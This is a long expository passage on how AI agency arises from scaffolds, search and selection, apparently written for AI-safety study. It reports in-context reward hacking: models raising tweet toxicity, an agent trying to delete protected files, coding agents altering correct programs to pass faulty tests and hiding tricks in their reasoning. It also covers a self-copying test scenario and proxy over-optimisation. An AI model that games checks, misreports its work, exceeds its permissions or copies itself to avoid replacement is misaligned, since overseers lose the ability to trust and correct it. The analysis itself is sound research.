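Real recommenders have the influence that the simulation assumed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its predictor. For a video platform, this might be the change in the hours each viewer spends on a certain kind of video. The effect of any single change to the predictor gives a lower bound on this power, so the paper proposes using existing measurements of how much a video's position on the page affects viewing.

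"Performative Power" proves a limit on how much more a firm can gain by steering people's behavior than by training on past data. The limit shrinks with the firm's performative power, meaning its ability to change how people behave, so a firm with little of it has little to gain from steering, however it trains its models. In the paper's market model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. A powerful firm can steer by choosing models through A/B tests, which show different versions to different users and compare the results.

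Performative power measures what a firm could do, so finding that viewers watch whatever a platform puts at the top doesn't show that the platform's model has learned to make them more predictable. To show that, researchers would need to compare models the firm chose using past data with models it chose through live tests, and see whether the second group changed users more.

The evidence on chat systems has the same gap. The experiment with causal-inference specialists showed that a chat system can shift people's conclusions, but nobody was rewarding the model for doing so. Developers do train chat systems on human ratings, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that this rewards outputs for their effects on the raters, citing flattery as a present-day result. But when a rater marks one answer and moves on, the model is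 rewarded for pleasing her at the time and gains nothing from changing what she will prefer next month.

### Why most predictors don't face this reward

Most predictors learn from records that their own outputs can't affect. A weather model's forecasts can't change the rain, and a language model in its first phase of training is scored on text that already exists. Some of that text now comes from earlier language models, but training on it is a form of retraining, which treats the data as fixed. Developers can also rule out any reward for shaping outcomes, either by never letting the effects of deployed outputs influence which model training produces (consequence-invariant training) or by scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody has read.

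The worry applies only if the predictions reach people who can change the outcome, and the changed outcome counts in the score of the model that caused it. An hour-long A/B test may not meet the second condition, because users hardly have time to change. A language model would meet both if its developer released several versions, assigned each user to one version for several months, and then kept the version that by then best predicted what its own users would type next.

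## What happens when a language model is run in a loop with tools?

Today's AI agents run on roughly the kind of "master" program that Jaan Tallinn warned about in 2011, and it is short. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, print a version for controlling robots that fits in fewer than twenty lines. It goes round the same steps as the scaffolds that write software:

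1. Build the context, meaning the text that the model will read: standing instructions, a list of tools, the task, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Call the model on that text.
3. Read the model's output as an action, by looking for a tool call in an agreed format.
4. Execute the call.
5. Append the output and its result to the record.
6. Repeat until the model produces an output with no tool call, or until a limit on time, money or turns runs out.

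Suppose a shop owner types, "What were our takings in September?", and the scaffold gives the model one tool, which runs commands on her computer. On the first turn the model outputs a command that lists the files in a folder, and the scaffold appends the list, which includes a spreadsheet for September. On the second turn the model outputs a short program that adds up the spreadsheet's last column. The program crashes, and the scaffold appends the error message: row 212 contains "12,50", which is not a valid number. On the third turn the model outputs a new version, which changes commas to decimal points before adding and prints 8417.50. On the fourth turn the model outputs a sentence with the total and doesn't output a command, so the scaffold shows her the sentence and stops.

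The scaffold ran the same frozen model four times. The third input was the second input plus the failed program and the error message.

A language model in a loop can pass the adaptation test for agency, while a single call fails it. If the model controls the thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room, and it reads that the room is at 62°F and the target is 70, a single call will return "on", however the heater is wired. In a loop, the next inputs record that the heater went on and the room fell to 60 and then 58, and a capable model will output "off" or suggest checking the wiring. Its output now depends on what its earlier outputs did. Reid and colleagues also don't count a system as an AI agent unless it has such a loop.

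### What tools, memory, retries and sub-tasks add

Tools let a model's outputs have effects and give it facts that its weights don't hold. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about time, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9% and a larger one without tools scored 0.8%.

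A model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to supply its memory. The shop owner's question still shapes the fourth turn only because the scaffold puts it back into the text each time. Wang and colleagues sort this text by how long it lasts. Rules and lessons from earlier sessions stay throughout, new camera images and other readings replace the old ones before each decision, and the record of outputs and results grows. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold also has to compress the record, which engineers call compaction.

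Retries can stop small failures from adding up. If each step of a task works 85% of the time, all ten steps of a ten-step task work only 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues show that if the scaffold checks every step and allows up to k attempts, the chance of a real success at each step is pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where p is the chance that one attempt works, α is the chance that the check is right, and r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α is the chance that the check triggers another attempt. With five attempts and a perfect check, the ten-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time. With a check that is right nine times in ten, it succeeds 82% of the time. With a check no better than a coin toss, it succeeds only 14% of the time, less often than with no retries, because the scaffold throws away good steps and accepts bad ones. Programmers have spent decades building error messages and tests that are nearly always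 right, which helps to explain why agents became useful in software first.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In the shop owner's case, the second attempt was more likely to succeed than the first because the model could use the error message.

A scaffold can also let the model hand part of a job to a fresh copy of itself, which works in its own context and returns only an answer. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyzed a model that does this with two tools. "Call" pauses the current text and opens a new one containing only the sub-problem, and "return" discards the intermediate work and passes the answer back to the paused text. They proved that with each text limited to about S tokens, this system can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A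 model that reasons in one unbroken text would need a text of that exponential length.

In their construction, each text holds the problem plus some extra tokens for keeping its place. The number of extra tokens grows with the logarithm of the running time, so going from a million steps to a billion adds only about half as many again. A model that instead periodically summarises its own text can solve only problems that need a working memory of about S, and Yang and colleagues proved that no method confined to one text does better. One level of sub-tasks matches this limit, and deeper nesting exceeds it.

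The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. The total computation may also become enormous, and sub-tasks don't help if the problem is too long to read. Yang and colleagues ran two small tests, one on logic puzzles with a fine-tuned language model and one on 4×4 Go with a small model trained from scratch. In both, nested sub-tasks improved accuracy on long problems while each text stayed short.

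### From ReAct to the coding agents

The pattern dates from 2022, when researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions and their results. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) recounts several later additions. Reflexion had the model write notes on its failures and kept them for the next attempt. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working programs as skills to reuse. SWE-agent showed that the commands a scaffold offers for navigating and editing a codebase can materially affect the results.

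Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in spring 2023, introduced the public to the loop. A user typed in a goal, and the program called GPT-4 again and again, with access to the web and files. It became famous within weeks, but it often got stuck repeating the same steps and seldom finished anything substantial. Claude Code and Codex, which professional programmers now use every day, run on much the same loop.

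Auto-GPT already had tools, memory and a goal, so the loop alone can't explain why later agents were more capable; the models had also changed. Reid and colleagues date the start of the rapid rise in agents' abilities to late 2024, and call a scaffold necessary but not sufficient.

### How much does the scaffold contribute?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games that come with no instructions. A player has to discover the rules by acting, and the score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter.

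The two scaffolds differed in what they carried from one call to the next, and neither taught the model the games. The Standard harness kept the notes the model chose to write. The adapter also preserved the model's reasoning from earlier calls and compacted long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. More surprisingly, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

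An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar gap between harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8% in the official Standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 55 points, and then changing the harness added another 37. Many people credited the model with the whole difference between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%.

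François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

Rodionov tested how much custom-made scaffolds help and whether a general one could match them. He ran one general agent, built on Codex, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 text mazes and 89 practical command-line tasks, without changing its code between them. The agent had two versions, which differed by a single instruction. In the baseline, the model had to keep working until it finished. In the other, it had to stop and report whenever it was unsure, and a script then replied with a reminder of the goal and no advice. He compared both versions with two agents adapted to ARC-AGI-3. One added a script that restarted a lost game. The other, fully specialised, also organised the record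 by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Fully specialised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

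These scores are on public games, so they aren't comparable with ARC Prize's, which come from games it has not released. The restart script is the most instructive case because the model had already read the rule for when to restart and could restart at any time. Moving that decision into a script still closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap to the specialised agent. Evidently, a scaffold can consistently apply a rule that the model has read but doesn't apply reliably.

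Specialisation beat the baseline by 26 points with the weakest setup, about 21 with the middle two, and 8 with the strongest, where scores were approaching the maximum. The stop-and-report instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, by up to 5 points, but on the command-line tasks it sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt slightly. The better ARC-AGI-3 scores always cost more, and Rodionov couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better procedure and how much from extra computation. He also cites a comparison of five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, in which the choice of model explained more of the variation than the design did.

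### Loops that optimise the wrong thing

Those scores all measure skill, but a loop can also change how a system uses that skill, because it lets the system improve on a measure that leaves out something people care about. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described the same effect in models whose weights never change and called it in-context reward hacking.

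*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two findings. GPT-4, asked to rewrite tweets repeatedly to increase engagement, produced increasingly toxic tweets. An agent built on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files in order to complete its task. In both cases, the instructions stated only the goal and did not ask for toxicity or file deletion.

Wan and colleagues then measured how often toxicity rose over the course of the rewriting. It rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. Random variation alone would produce a rise in about half of runs, so the GPT-3.5 figure means little by itself, although a statistical test on the size of the trends did find a rise. In simulated tasks with tools, a GPT-4 judge found unsafe behaviour of this kind in 22% to 33% of runs. Wan and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the model first lists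 the safety constraints that the user left out, then generates and ranks several candidate actions. This cut the rate to between 4% and 7%.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a separate team, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), had one copy of a model edit college application essays while a second copy graded them and gave feedback. After five rounds with GPT-3.5, the grader's marks had climbed well above those of human readers, who thought the last versions had got worse. A third copy, which graded each essay without having read the conversation, gave marks close to the human ones. When the editor and the grader had read different amounts of the conversation, the gap between grader and humans was no longer statistically significant. All three copies had the same weights, so the inflated marks came from the shared conversation history that the editor and grader had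 built up in the loop. The effect was milder with GPT-4, and human marks rose in the later rounds.

Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models results from faulty tests and let them change their programs but not the tests. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to fit the faulty tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that such tricks can also spread from one coding agent to another. In its experiments, agents submitted code containing a trick, but their written reasoning left it out or presented it as a precaution. The models could still recognise the mechanism as a trick, but justified it when they assessed their own actions.

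### Answers and conduct

If behaviour depends on the loop, a model's answers about what it would do may be a poor guide to what it does. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences, offer a choice of actions, and count the acceptable answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these questionnaires can't support conclusions about agents, because an agent differs from the model answering the question in what it reads, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how the scaffold organises its reasoning.

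One illustration is a model that could copy itself to escape replacement. A questionnaire tells the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly make a copy, then asks whether it would. When the model runs as an agent, it instead sees a screen full of ordinary office text: messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, and a cheerful email from which it could infer that a new model arrives tomorrow. Nothing on the screen raises an ethical question or lists the options. A model that answers the questionnaire correctly has shown that it can recognise a test question about self-preservation.

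Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect evidence that models can behave differently as agents than in chat. In one set of experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried out the same requests inside an agent scaffold, without any trick to get round their training. Another team found the same for agents that control a web browser. In a third study, researchers gave a misaligned model standard training on human ratings, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open. Their case is strongest against questionnaires that claim to measure something as broad as "safety". Testing models on long, realistic transcripts instead of short questions would remove much of the difference they describe, because each call inside a loop is itself a single call on a long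 text.

### Is the agency in the scaffold or in the model?

One interpretation is that the agency comes from the scaffold. The model maps text to text, and the loop, the tools and the typed goal turn it into an agent, as the pricing program did with the shop's sales predictor. The competing interpretation is that training had already given the model a disposition to pursue goals, and the scaffold only let the model act on it.

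The pricing program contained a line that compared predicted takings and chose the highest, but the loop that Wang and colleagues print doesn't compare anything. It passes text back and forth, so the step from an error message to a better program happened inside the model. Auto-GPT's failures suggest the same, because a similar loop produced little until the models improved. Even the extra 37 points that Astra gained on ARC-AGI-3 came from giving the model back its own earlier reasoning.

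That shows an ability to pursue a goal written in the input. A disposition is a tendency to pursue some goal that the input doesn't supply, and here there is better evidence that the scaffold is responsible. In the tweet, essay and maze experiments, the goal came from the instructions. Some of the persistence also came from outside the model. When Rodionov's agent stopped before the end of a game, his script told it to continue. The gap between refusing in chat and complying in a scaffold fits either explanation. The scaffold may have produced the harmful conduct, or developers may have trained the model to refuse in conversations without changing an older tendency to comply elsewhere.

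Better experiments could show whether the agency lies in the model or in the scaffold. Researchers could put one model into many scaffolds, with different prompts and tools, and look for aims that appear in all of them even though no prompt mentions them. They could also leave the goal out, or let the system reach it early, and see whether it keeps acting. If the agency lies in the scaffold, the behaviour should change with the scaffold and stop when the task ends.

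A more informative experiment would keep the scaffold fixed and change the training. Developers have versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning, and could run each in the same loop. If a version trained only to predict text recovers from failed commands nearly as well as the finished model, prediction plus a loop is enough for goal pursuit. If the model recovers only after reinforcement learning, the training matters more than the loop. A model trained only on text would need a few worked examples to learn the format of a tool call. Even if it succeeded, it might be imitating how programmers in its training text responded to results, rather than adapting to results itself.

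The experiments on tweets, essays and ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because developers had already trained the models to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues' small Go model comes closer. It learned from scratch by imitating the written traces of an exact solver. The call and return tools let it carry out longer searches than it could in a single text, but nothing in its task responded to what it did, so it had no chance to adapt.

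Whether agency lies in the scaffold or in the model affects what a safety measure can achieve. If it lies in the scaffold, an operator can turn the system back into a predictor by removing the tools and the loop. But if the model has goals of its own, removing the scaffold only hides them. In either case, the company that trains a model controls few of the scaffolds that other people build around it, and a basic one takes fewer than twenty lines of code.

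## Can searching over a model's outputs create goal pursuit?

Software can steer toward an outcome by generating many outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores best, without feeding any results back into the model.

Suppose the shop manager's software asks a language model 100 times for a plan to raise takings. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the plans differ. One is to open on Sundays, and another is to start a loyalty card. A second program, the scorer, estimates the takings each plan would bring, and the software shows the manager the plan with the highest estimate. The model has no goal in this setup, since it would output the same mix of plans even if customers hated loyalty cards. The scorer only outputs numbers. Together, the model and scorer select a plan for its expected effect on takings, and they would select a different one if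 the estimates changed enough to put another plan on top.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n outputs from a model, scores them all, and releases the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that developers use it to improve answers without retraining the model. Attackers also use it, sampling repeatedly until a model gives an answer it would usually refuse to give.

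The usual measure of how far selection moves a model from its normal behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Selection makes each output more or less likely by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that factor over the outputs the software releases, measured in nats. For best-of-n, we can calculate it by ranking all possible outputs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The best of n draws falls below rank u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of outputs near rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100 this is 3.6 nats, so a typical released output has become about 37 times as likely.

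Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. They used a coin toss to show how loose the bound can be. If heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, the best of many tosses is almost always heads. That makes heads at most twice as likely as in a single toss, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact for long texts, because the model is very unlikely to produce the same one twice.

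A rare output can become common while this average still looks modest. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is to flood a rival shop with fake one-star reviews, and the scorer ranks it first because it would raise revenue the most. The software releases that plan whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws (n) | Most the output distribution can move | Highest possible win rate | Chance of releasing the fake-review plan |
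| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 nats | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 99.9% | 63% |

The win rate is how often the scorer prefers the released plan to a single fresh draw. Beirami and colleagues proved that with n draws it can't exceed n/(n + 1). Going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises that ceiling by nine percentage points and raises the chance of the fake-review plan from 1% to 63%.

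No component changes between the first row and the last, so inspecting the model's weights or the scorer's code would reveal nothing new. At n = 1,000 the software releases the plan most of the time, but a tester who read 100 single answers from the model would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. Selection can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, so a plan that the model never produces stays at zero.

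### Tree search and evolutionary search

Best-of-n draws each sample independently, so a good plan among the first ten doesn't improve the next ten. Other methods use early results to guide the rest of the search.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, combines a neural network with tree search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search follows promising moves several turns ahead, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and uses the resulting estimates to evaluate the moves it started from. In DeepMind's tests, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 400 points on this scale means about ten wins for every loss.

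The network in those tests was a predictor. According to DeepMind (2017), it starts with no knowledge of Go, plays against itself with the help of the search, and learns to predict the moves and the eventual winner. The search then uses the improved network. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Even the rating of 3,055 is partly due to search, because the network learned to predict moves that the search had picked.

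Evolutionary program search applies a similar idea to code. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, had a language model write variations on short programs, ran and scored each one, and put the best into later prompts. One of its programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

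AlphaEvolve, the more general successor that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on programs of many kinds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system picks programs and prompts from its database and gives them to language models, which write modified code.
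3. The system compiles the new code, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, along with some that the system keeps for variety, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Researchers have since applied it and its imitators to many problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source version to look for grids that hold as many ones as possible without containing a forbidden pattern. It notes that an AlphaEvolve-style search happens entirely while the models are running, with no training on the target problem.

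*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls code generation on its own "aimless" and says the database and the evaluator give it direction. In the shop example, too, the goal comes from the scorer. People can also use one search to find another. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that were themselves search algorithms. Calling a language model takes much more computation than running a search program it has written, so the program can be run millions of times.

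Newer systems hand more of the search to the model. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds one agent that looks up ideas and another that fixes bugs, because good ideas can run short in the broader sciences. *AgentDiscover* (2026) notes that in AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the model only proposes candidates inside a loop that people designed. It instead lets an agent run the search, with a separate verifier to score the results. Because the model now decides what to try next, a choice AlphaEvolve leaves to the scaffold, any goal pursuit is no longer confined to the scaffold.

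### Asking a predictor for a high score

A predictor can also do the selecting itself, if its training data include scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model on records of past behaviour in games and simulated robots. Each record alternated between the state of the game, the action taken, and the total reward still to come. The model learned only to predict the next action. To use it, the researchers gave it a high total, let it predict the action that usually goes with that total, subtracted any reward received from the total, and repeated.

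Prompting a model for a high total reward has much the same effect as sampling many actions and keeping those that led to a high total. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room, and open a door in the third. The training data came from agents that moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. A model trained to imitate all of these records succeeded less than 2% of the time. When prompted for success, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 records and 94.6% after 10,000. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it averaged 74.7 points, on a scale where an expert scores 100, against 63.9 for a leading reinforcement learning method. It did far worse than that method on the Atari game Qbert.

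According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally ask for a total higher than the theoretical maximum to draw out better behaviour. In Seaquest, another Atari game, Chen and colleagues could get higher scores than any in the data by asking for them. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the approach's central limitation as difficulty with stitching, which means joining the good opening of one record to the good ending of another.

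Luck is also a problem. If the records include people who bought lottery tickets, nearly all of the highest totals will belong to winners, and a model asked for such a total will output "buy a ticket". This accurately predicts what people with such totals did, but it is bad advice.

### When the score is an imperfect proxy

The fake reviews ranked first because the scorer counted only takings. For chatbots, the scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when selection relies more heavily on such a proxy.

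Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels, used the proxies to select answers, and graded the selected answers with the gold model.

As selection got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the score for some proxy peaked at 19 draws, the whole gain would be gone by about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000.

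"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" discusses several reasons why a proxy fails, including noise, which gives some answers high marks by luck. The simple kind of noise it analyses makes selection less effective but can't lower the true score. The paper attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also raised the true score and then lowered it, along a different curve.

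*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

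σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit comes from how far the system moves from its normal behaviour. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest.

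Once K passes roughly log(pM), further selection risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, K is about log n, so the useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The greatest possible gain grows much more slowly because of the logarithm, and doubling it takes roughly a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model as the human judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

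Both sets of experiments used a model in place of human raters, so they don't measure a second gap, between what raters mark as good and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

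### Quantilisers

One remedy is to stop always choosing the highest-scoring output. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced one way to do this, Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers". The announcement illustrates the problem with a program that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might ordinarily come up with. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, any plan in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and every other plan is never picked. No plan's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times the harm expected from the base distribution. This holds even for harms nobody thought to describe, provided the harm depends on the plan and not on how it was picked.

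If the shop's software drew 1,000 plans and picked one at random from the best 100, it would release the fake-review plan 1% of the time, compared with 63% if it always picked the best plan.

If scores follow a bell curve, a quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of outputs averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.24 for the best of 1,000 outputs. Best-of-10 has the same worst-case factor of ten as the quantiliser but averages only 1.54, so the quantiliser gets a higher average score for the same worst-case risk.

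Chen and colleagues in effect tried quantilising on recorded behaviour when they trained models to imitate only the best 10% of their data. Across eight robot datasets, these models averaged 56.7 points, about the same as the Decision Transformer's 56.1 and above the 39.5 from imitating everything. They did badly on Atari, where data were already scarce and the best 10% left few examples to learn from. In Breakout, they scored 28.5, compared with 138.9 from imitating everything.

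The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary plans already carry a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster, quantilising at q = 0.1 can raise it to one in 100. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. Suppose a disaster needs three separate steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance. The base risk is one in a billion, but quantilising each step at q = 0.1 can raise it a thousandfold, to one in a million.

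A quantiliser also usually misses rare good plans along with rare bad ones. If one program in a million would set a mathematical record, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 finds it at most once in 100,000 tries on average. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could take the maximum on mathematical problems because their evaluators checked the answer itself, which left much less of a proxy to exploit. Quantilising makes more sense for the shop, where plenty of ordinary plans are good enough and nobody can write down everything a plan must avoid.

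### Which of these systems are agents?

Whether a search system passes the adaptation test depends largely on what the scorer computes.

A program that draws 100 plans and releases the one with the fewest spelling mistakes is only selecting, because it would release the same plan even if that plan were certain to bankrupt the shop. A program that chooses among plans by estimating their takings from last month's sales passes the test for goal pursuit, as the pricing program did. A reward model falls in between. Its scores partly reflect what raters expected an answer to do, but they stay fixed once training ends. If a supplier started offering discounts to everybody who asked, plans to ask for one would score no higher until the developers retrained the reward model on new ratings.

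Kenton and colleagues analyse a recommender for which this makes a practical difference. Tom Everitt (also one of Kenton's co-authors) and others had earlier proposed it as a safer design because it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the user's real clicks. They argued that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues concluded that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit the model to past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions shift after they see a recommendation. If those reactions changed, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By their test, that counts as influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the system never optimises for real clicks.

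AlphaGo Zero passes the test within its game, as a chess engine does, because of its search. If the rules in its simulator changed, the search could find moves suited to the new rules, but the network alone would keep outputting moves suited to the old ones until it was retrained. AlphaEvolve passes more fully because it scores programs by running them, so on a different chip, different programs would be fastest and survive. A trained Decision Transformer should mostly fail. If the game's controls were reversed, the actions that went with high total rewards in its training records would now lose, and it would need new records to learn that.

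Even when it passes the test, a single round of selection falls short of full goal pursuit, which includes adjusting to obstacles. Best-of-n accounts for a supplier's refusal only if the scorer predicts it. After a refusal, the software produces a new plan only if someone runs it again with that information in the input, or if it runs in a loop with tools.

An operator can usually undo this kind of agency by setting n back to 1. But Beirami and colleagues note that developers also train models to imitate their own best-of-n outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2. After such training, a single output already resembles the best of many, and the operator has no separate scorer to switch off.

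## Does answering a hard question already require planning?

A model may still search for an answer when its operator takes the first output, with no scorer and no loop. Suppose a town council asks an oracle, "How can we finance and build a hospital?" The hospital will cost $200 million. The town has $40 million, and state law lets it borrow no more than $100 million. A good answer has to cover the remaining $60 million, which means trying ideas, working out their consequences and dropping those that fail. The resulting plan will contain instrumental goals, such as getting a licence and winning over lenders, even if the system has no interest in hospitals.

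A predictor can answer some questions without searching for a plan. People have written many guides to building hospitals, and a predictor could repeat the standard advice as easily as it names the capital of France, because the people who wrote the guides did the searching. But if the standard advice is to borrow the whole $160 million, this town can't follow it. The more unusual the question, the less a system can rely on plans that other people have already found.

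### Yudkowsky on planning oracles

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. Karnofsky's code for a tool looped through every possible action, which no computer can do. A hospital plan with a hundred yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Yudkowsky said he would start with A* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial routes first. If that was too slow, he would use a faster version whose route may be longer than the best one by up to a known factor. A planner's answer therefore depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

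Search can be very hard even when a program can compute the exact result of every move. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He argued that an oracle able to improve on people's best work would have to do original research and write new programs.

Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky had not explained how four parts of a planning oracle would work. One identifies what the user wants, one predicts consequences, one finds a good plan without checking every possible plan, and one explains the plan to the user. An agent also needs the first three, so he expected a planning oracle to have the same safety problems.

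The explainer adds another problem, because the reasons for an answer may be too complex for people to follow. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of positions. An oracle might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The oracle's builders could give higher scores to plans that the user understands. The system would then choose words for their effect on the user's mind, and the builders would have to specify which effect they wanted.

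In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. That answer does well on a score that rewards accurate beliefs, because he did die soon. A score that rewards good outcomes has a different flaw, because a false explanation may lead people to act better than a true one.

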